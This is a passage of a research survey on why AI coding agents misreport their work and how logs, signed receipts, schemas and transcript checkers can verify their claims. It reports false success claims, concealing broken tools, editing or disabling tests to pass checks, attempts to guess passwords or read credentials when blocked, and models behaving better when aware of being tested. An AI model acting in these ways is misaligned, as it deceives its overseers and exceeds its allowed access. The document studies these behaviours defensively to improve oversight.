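| Yang and colleagues | at least one unfaithful claim | reports from real sessions | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | unfaithful claim | individual claims | about 20% |
| Tang and colleagues | inaccurate report that a developer disputed | all complaints | 23% |
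| Advani | false success in customer service | all runs | 6% |
| Advani | false success in customer service | failed runs | 36% |
| Advani | false success in AppWorld | failed runs with a recorded status | 76% |
| *AgentSWE* | contradicted claim in any test case | delivered agents | 39% |

The figures near the middle of this range are similar only by coincidence, since they measure different errors in different settings. The figures from Yang and colleagues are the most relevant to a developer reading an agent's ordinary report, although they come from people who use agents in public projects and agreed to share their logs.

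The setting matters even within one study. In Advani's airline and retail tasks, false successes made up 45% and 47% of failures, but they made up only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the system's state independently. Advani suggests that such checks discourage false claims, but only one domain had them, so other differences could be responsible.

Agents that test their code may also have fewer chances to be wrong about it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) confirmed only 13 overclaims by four coding agents. Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 of their steps.

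### Tests by model developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement over the GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested. One evaluation uses coding tasks to measure how often a model makes false statements about completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a second evaluation, where the task requires a web search but the search tool is unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

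OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions that its products use to prevent it, so the results don't indicate how often users will see false reports. A more realistic test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. An automatic monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks with GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as a typical example, but the flags also cover many other kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and this awareness may have improved its behaviour.

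Anthropic also scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, according to Smyth and colleagues. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents it delegates work to) without verifying them.

### When the agent lacks the fact

Some false claims arise because the agent never received the information it reports. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of the runs that gave a wrong answer, depending on the model. The software running the models caused much of this. Commercial models had 469 wrong runs in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of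 runs with this software and in 93.5% with a different interface.

A tool can also run and return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested this by asking models for exact values that only a tool could supply, then returning unusable output. Changes to the prompt reduced fabrication when they gave the model an explicit alternative to answering. This suggests that models invent values partly because the prompt offers no other acceptable response.

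Missing information can't explain most of the false claims about reading files, because the text available to the model included the agent's own tool calls. Missing information may matter more when agents delegate work to subagents. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them reduced false claims of a full review from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, mainly because more reviews were complete. Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Perhaps the main agent couldn't tell what its subagents had skipped, but the reviews that remained incomplete may also have been the harder ones.

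### Lost or summarised context

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session an agent may lose track of its earlier work or have to rely on a summary of it. There is little evidence that this causes much misreporting. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all complaints to lost context, although they couldn't determine the cause of nearly half of the inaccurate reports.

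Smyth and colleagues made sure all the files in each task fit in the commercial models' context windows. Their security task contained 17,381 tokens, less than 4% of the smallest window. In one run of this task, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, reported reading "the full service source" and missed all four planted defects. Lost context may still matter in days-long sessions, which these short tasks don't represent.

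### Training that rewards reports of success

Developers train a model with graders, which are programs or other models that score its attempts. A grader that can't distinguish finished work from a convincing report rewards both. Smyth and colleagues trace this explanation to OpenAI's o3, which the research group Transluce investigated in 2025 for claiming to have taken actions it hadn't. OpenAI attributed the false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so that training evidently didn't carry over to this kind of task.

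The direction of the errors fits this explanation. In *AgentSWE*'s building and optimisation tasks, agents claimed completion in all nine unsupported reports. None of their 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. If agents were just careless, they should sometimes understate their work too.

There is also evidence that confident language misleads graders. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and the models gave higher ratings to runs with confident language whether or not the task was done. Yang and colleagues cite a related case from training, in which Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates tool output, learned to add assurances of success. This raised its scores from a judge without making its simulations more accurate.

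None of this isolates the effect of the reward, which would require training the same model with and without it. Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the grader accepting false reports. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. False reports would then appear only later, on longer tasks.

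### Pressure from impossible tasks

Agents may also misreport when they have no honest way to succeed. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments by Guo and colleagues in which agents faced broken tools or missing files, concealed the problem and reported success. They also cite the evaluation group METR, which found the most cheating on its hardest tasks.

Agents also misreport their work on tasks they could have completed. Every review in Smyth and colleagues' main experiment was feasible, and Advani found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. The effort a task requires may matter more than whether it is possible. Reading 240 proofs takes many steps, and a model graded only on its report has little reason to do it when it can claim in one sentence that it did.

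## Which of an agent's claims can be tied to recorded facts?

A coding agent's report can include both "I installed `requests`" and "the new design is easier to maintain". A program can check the installation in milliseconds, but no record can establish whether the design is easier to maintain. How far the methods from code generation apply to reports therefore depends on what could verify each claim.

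| What could verify the claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Membership in a list | "pandas tables have a method `head`" | look up the name |
| An event in a log | "I ran the test suite" | search the log for the command |
| A result that someone can reproduce | "The tests pass" | run them again |
| A judgement | "The new design is easier to maintain" | weigh the evidence |

An agent's claims can be checked most reliably against a list of valid names. *PackMonitor* uses such a list for package names, and *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) uses one for the tools that an agent can call. Many safeguards decide which registered tools an agent may use, so they never examine calls to unregistered tools. Looking up every tool and argument name before running a call catches these.

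Whether a claim about an event can be checked depends on what was recorded. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied language-model agents trading in a simulation. The agents made 137 false claims about payments and 70 about product transfers. Every payment claim could be checked against a ledger, but almost none of the transfer claims could be checked with the inventory tools, which showed only current totals. Access to the ledger didn't prevent errors. In 73% of the false payment claims, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day, so a person or a separate program has to compare the claim with the record.

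Many false claims in coding reports can't be checked against a log alone. Of the 339 withdrawn or corrected claims that Yang and colleagues analysed, at most 73 (22%) misstated an observation or credited a result to the wrong source, object or version. In one of the other cases, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user that a new search would show all the serious findings, but the page still requested 100 results each time. A log would confirm the edit, but someone would have to run the page or read its code to discover that the edit had no effect there.

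### "All 42 tests pass after my fix"

This sentence sounds like one claim about a reproducible result, but it rests on several recorded facts.

| Question | Where to find the answer | How the sentence can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the code? | the commit (a saved version with its own identifier) and any unsaved edits | the agent changed a file after the test run |
| Which command? | the session's log | the agent ran only one folder of tests |
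| Which exit code? | the number the command returned, usually 0 for success | the agent piped the output through a filter, and the log holds the filter's exit code |
| Which tests ran? | the test program's summary | skipped tests usually leave the exit code at 0 |
| Did the tests change? | a comparison of the test files before and after | the agent deleted a check or marked a test as skipped |

The words "after my fix" also suggest that the tests pass because of the fix. To check that, someone has to run the same tests on the old version and see at least one fail.

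Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give an exact condition for when a record is enough to settle a claim. Let *E*(*s*) be the record that a session *s* leaves behind, and let *c*(*s*) be true or false depending on whether the claim holds in that session. The record is sufficient if, for every two possible sessions *s* and *t*,

*E*(*s*) = *E*(*t*) implies *c*(*s*) = *c*(*t*)

Suppose an agent claims that all 42 tests passed, but the log keeps only the exit code. That code is 0 if all 42 passed, and also if 40 passed and the agent had marked the other two as skipped, so it can't confirm the claim. Logging the test program's summary as well would distinguish the two cases.

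Zhu and Chang applied the condition to simulated negotiations between buyers and sellers. A generic signed record of each deal was not enough to settle any of the 12 claims they wanted to check, because it left out necessary inputs. Their full record, which they designed for this purpose, was enough to settle all 12. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to decide which claims its reports may contain before deciding what to log.

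Real sessions show why the version matters. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote that its fix was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed. Another agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Comparing commit identifiers would have exposed both errors. In four of the six unsupported reports on building tasks in *AgentSWE*, the agent claimed that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version of that code never ran.

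### Tool calls that must fit a schema

Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests such as `run_tests(path="tests/")`. A schema lists the available tools and the name and type of each tool's arguments. Constrained decoding can enforce this schema much as it enforced web API specifications, so the model can call only a listed tool, with only that tool's arguments and values of the right type.

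An agent can also report through a tool call. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from software repair tasks, in which an agent finishes by calling `task_complete` with a `verified` field set to true or false. The schema restricts the field to those two values, but it accepts `verified=true` whether or not the agent tested anything.

A serious objection to using constrained decoding for reports is that output can fit a schema and still be wrong. Experiments on tool calls support this objection. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. Enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote well-formed calls, and the schema didn't change their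 accuracy. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) likewise made every tool call fit its schema, yet some calls still contained a value that was permitted but wrong.

Enforcing a schema can even make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was well-formed, both when Ray enforced the schema and when the prompt only asked for the format, but 91.5% of the entries were correct without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Constraints may reduce accuracy more in such a small model than in the models behind current coding agents.

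Even stronger models follow a required structure more reliably than they fill it with correct values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from texts into a fixed structure. GPT-5.4 followed the structure 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of the values exactly right. The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong when the reference answer is "American".

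A claim in a fixed form can still be false, but the form makes false content easier to find. A program can compare `verified=true` with the log directly, whereas it would first have to interpret a sentence such as "everything looks good now". The comparison works best when a formal rule or record covers the value. In *Gecko* (2026), schema rules caught every badly formed argument in a set of tool calls. A second language model caught 60% to 70% of the errors in which an argument was well-formed but wrong, such as a company's name, `Apple Inc.`, where the tool expected its stock symbol, `AAPL`.

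### Fields with no honest answer

Suppose an agent never ran the tests, but its report form accepts only "passed" or "failed" as the test result. Both answers would be false, so constrained decoding that enforces the form makes an honest report impossible. *PackMonitor* similarly forces a model that has begun an installation command to name some real package.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models a social media post with 12,400 likes but none of the text of its replies, and asked them to describe how people had reacted. Usman compared free-text answers with answers on two forms. One form had a required field for the mood of the replies, and the other also allowed "insufficient evidence".

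Answers that invented a reaction, in percent:

| Model | Free text | Required fields | Fields that allow "insufficient evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine open models | 65–100 | 100 | 60–100 |

Opus usually avoided inventing an answer by breaking the required format, which could crash the software reading its output. GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers when the format allowed an honest one. The open models mostly ignored that option, even when constrained decoding guaranteed that it was available. The kind of field also mattered. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 a support ticket without the call transcript, it invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases because it had to pick from a list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write that it had none.

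Experiments on tool choice also give mixed results for an added "none" option. In one setting of *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), requiring a one-line answer made the model 20.0 points less accurate at recognising when no tool was needed. Restricting the answer to a list that included `None` recovered 19.5 of those points and also improved the model's choice of tool when it needed one. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), a similar restriction raised one model's accuracy at choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%. But on a different test, it lowered another model's reliability from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the list made the model more likely to pick a tool when none fitted.

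Chen and colleagues tested the same idea on coding agents. They gave eight models repair tasks that the agents couldn't finish without outside help, for example because the source folder was read-only. Agents could always stop and report `verified=false`, yet 34.0% of runs continued until the 80-step limit. Adding a tool called `escalate_to_human`, with instructions to use it for such obstacles, cut that share to 6.7%. The benefit varied by model, and the smallest, Qwen3-Coder 30B, asked for help in only 19.7% of these runs.

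An honest option is therefore necessary but not always enough. For a recorded fact such as a test run, a stronger reply to the objection is that a program can fill in the answer instead of the model. If the log contains no test command, the program can write "not run".

### Copying facts from the log

The software that runs an agent's commands, often called its harness, already has many of the facts that belong in a report. One way to use them is as follows:

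1. Each time the agent runs a command, the harness stores the command, the commit, any unsaved edits, the exit code and the output.
2. A small program extracts standard figures, such as "42 passed, 3 skipped".
3. When the agent finishes, the harness copies these values into the report. If a field has no matching record, it writes "not run" or "unknown".
4. The agent adds its explanation in a separate field and can't edit the copied values.

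A number that a program copies from the log will match the log unless the program has a bug. The number can still be misleading if it comes from the wrong test run, so the harness has to check that the commit in the record matches the version the agent delivered.

Chen and colleagues tried a partial version of this. They added a monitor to the harness to detect patterns of failure, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. The monitor then reminds the agent to consider what work it can still do and offers a help request already filled in with the observed errors and attempted commands. With this monitor, Qwen3-Coder 30B successfully asked for help in 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%. It solved 21.8% of tasks after a script removed the obstacle, up from 7.6%. The experiment introduced the reminder and the form together and didn't compare the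 accuracy of the reports, so it doesn't show how much copying the errors and commands into the request helped.

A harness can also point out facts to the agent before the agent writes. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an interface that checks tool results against expected properties. When a result fails, the interface keeps the original result and adds a note with the expected and observed values.

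Copying from a log helps only if the agent can't alter the log. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the harness signs a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and hashes (short fingerprints) of the input and output. The signature is computed from the main fields and a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't make a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

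The company running the agent holds that key and could still rewrite the log. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) addresses this by having the user keep signed checkpoints. Each contains a hash that depends on all the records up to that point, so if one of those records were changed later, the log would no longer match the checkpoint. Neither kind of signature shows that a tool's output was correct.

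### Checking each claim against the transcript

Even with copied fields, an agent writes some text of its own, which a separate checking program can compare with the record. In Basu's system, the model labels each claim as a direct result, an inference, a statement from an outside source or a statement that something was absent, and names the supporting receipt. The checking program then applies the rule for that kind of claim. For example, "I found no matching emails" needs a receipt with zero results. Between 85% and 92% of responses included the labels, depending on the model, and the system treats the rest as unsupported.

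Basu tested this on 1,200 responses with deliberately inserted errors and 600 without. It raised a false alarm on 4% of the correct responses.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" although there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
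| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but these six rates, which each cover the same number of cases, average 87%. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than the ones agents make themselves.

Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to check real reports by coding agents. The model receives the report and the record of the session up to that point. It lists the report's checkable claims, compares each one with the record, and returns a verdict with evidence and reasons. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim the researchers had found in earlier cases.

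In a test on 409 reports, FaithDetector found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the same reports, GPT-6 Astra found 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Out of 1,000 claims in such reports, FaithDetector would catch about 178 unfaithful ones, miss 27 and wrongly flag 18 faithful ones.

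FaithDetector correctly flagged an agent's claim that a list had "infinite scroll", because the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. It wrongly flagged a claim that `npm install` had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and `npm install` normally creates that file. A stricter standard of evidence prevents some false claims but also rules out reasonable inferences.

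Quotations are easier to test, because a program can check whether the quoted characters appear in the log. The output rules in *STaR-DRO* (2026), a system for labelling passages in messages, require every quoted passage to match the source exactly. This catches altered quotations but not misleading ones. The agent that announced "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output could have passed this check by quoting the remaining line word for word. Yang and colleagues suggest printing such a line next to the claim, so readers can see that the line only records a completed run.

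### Running the command again

The most direct way to check "all 42 tests pass" is to run the tests in a fresh copy of the delivered commit and compare the exit code and counts with the report. This can also reveal a required file that the agent didn't commit. If the agent falsely claims to have run the tests, they may still pass in the fresh copy, so only the log can show that the claim is false.

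Some steps give different results each time, including calls to language models and tests that depend on timing or a network. Zhu and Chang therefore replayed only the predictable steps. For 600 negotiations with rule-based sellers, they reproduced every result from the beginning. For another 792, most of which used language models, they started from the recorded offers and reproduced everything after that. A coding agent's work can be divided the same way, since a program's tests can be rerun without having the agent write the program again.

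The rules of the check can be wrong too. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined ten fixes that an agent on their own platform had announced as successful. For four of them, their check didn't find the announced code in the stated file. Two of these fixes were in other files, and a third was in a file with the right name in a folder the check hadn't searched. In the fourth case, the expected text was in the stated file, and Lei and Lei couldn't reproduce their own negative verdict. The file locations the agent gave were unreliable, but these four cases don't show that any fix was missing.

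### When the agent changes what the check reads

A rerun can give a false pass if the agent has edited the tests. Chen and colleagues observed this when agents couldn't change the source code. One agent disabled the failing test, and others used a file that loads before the tests to swap in a different version of the code. In 3.89% of blocked runs, the agent tried a workaround like these, or tried to guess passwords or read protected credentials, always after it had enough evidence to know that it needed help. The rate was highest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 18.0%. When agents had a tool for requesting help, the overall rate fell to 0.68%.

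The standard solution is to keep the original tests where the agent can't edit them and use those for the rerun. Some tasks require new or changed tests, so the report should also list every test file the agent edited and leave the changes for a reviewer to judge.

Protecting the tests isn't always enough, because they run the agent's code. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gives an example from the Python web framework Django. Programs often hold text back briefly before displaying it, and calling `flush()` should send it out at once. In one Django component, `flush()` did nothing. Qwen3-Coder 30B left it broken and made every `write()` flush the text instead. The official test does this:

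```python
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The last line checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point. The writes now caused a flush themselves, so the test passed without any change to the test file, and the agent reported a fix. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to `flush()`, the repair failed. It also crashed on outputs that accept text but can't flush, which had worked before.

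Another model, Devstral, repaired the method correctly and got the same results on the official test, so under Zhu and Chang's condition those results can't show whether `flush()` works. They show only that the official test passes, and a report that claimed only that would be true of both repairs.

An agent's code can also prevent a check from running. In another of Gao's cases, Devstral edited a function that the test program needed, and the tests crashed before they began, but the agent still claimed a fix. Gao records such a result as unknown rather than failed, because the tests never checked the repair. A harness that keeps this distinction can withhold "tests pass" unless it has recorded a pass. Gao's cases don't show how often either problem occurs.

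### True statements that mislead

An agent can satisfy every check described so far by leaving out whatever would look bad. A test for false statements would pass the agent in Smyth and colleagues' study that truthfully reported compiling every module but did not mention the files it had never opened. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims would encourage such omissions.

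One proposal is to test any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. In one of the proposal's examples, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had done only the preparatory work. An accurate correction keeps the other six and names the missing one. Withdrawing the whole statement would also remove the falsehood, but the user would no longer know that six tooltips had been added.

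A language model judged 3,149 of the help requests that Chen and colleagues collected. It rated nearly all of them as fully describing the obstacle and the help required, but it rated 35.7% as incomplete about the agent's own progress, such as which edits it had finished and whether it had tested them. Much of this information is in the log, so a harness could add it when the agent leaves it out.

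The best way to catch omissions is to set the list of required facts before the work begins. Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 planned runs in advance. When they withheld the final record of one run, their checker returned "inconclusive" because the list showed that a record was missing. A signature on the other 29 records couldn't have revealed the omission. For a code review, the harness could list all files at the start and print how many the agent opened.

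A fixed list covers only the omissions its designer expected. It can reveal an unopened file or a skipped test, but it won't have a field for a security weakness the agent noticed in an unrelated part of the program.

### Sound and complete reporters

The terms "sound" and "complete", which Biagiola and colleagues use for constrainers, can also describe an agent that reports. The agent is sound if it states only what the record supports, so an agent that reports nothing is trivially sound. An agent is complete if it can state everything true that matters.

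A report made only of copied fields would be nearly sound but far from complete. It could give the test results for a commit, but it couldn't warn that the fix is slow on large files or that the test data looks wrong. If the form had no place for such a warning, the agent might put it in an unsuitable field or leave it out. A constrained model did something similar when it wrote `isNaN` because it couldn't call `isPalindrome`. A free-text field next to the copied values avoids this, as long as readers can tell which parts come from the log and which are the agent's interpretation.

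The comparison isn't exact, because TypeScript's rules determine which programs are valid, whereas what matters in a report depends on what the reader is deciding. A developer about to release a program needs to know about a skipped payment test, but someone who only wants a rough prototype may not. Scoring can at least separate invented information from omitted information. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, counts a value as a hallucination if the source doesn't contain it, and as an omission if the source contains it but the output leaves it out.

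Only some of these conclusions have been tested on coding agents. Transcript checks found most of the false claims in real reports, and a tool for requesting help made blocked agents stop sooner. The evidence on schemas comes mainly from single tool calls and forms. The claims that copied fields would make coding reports more accurate and that an incomplete form would distort them are inferences from code generation. Researchers could test them by giving the same agents the same tasks with free-text reports, copied fields or both, and counting the false claims and omissions in each.
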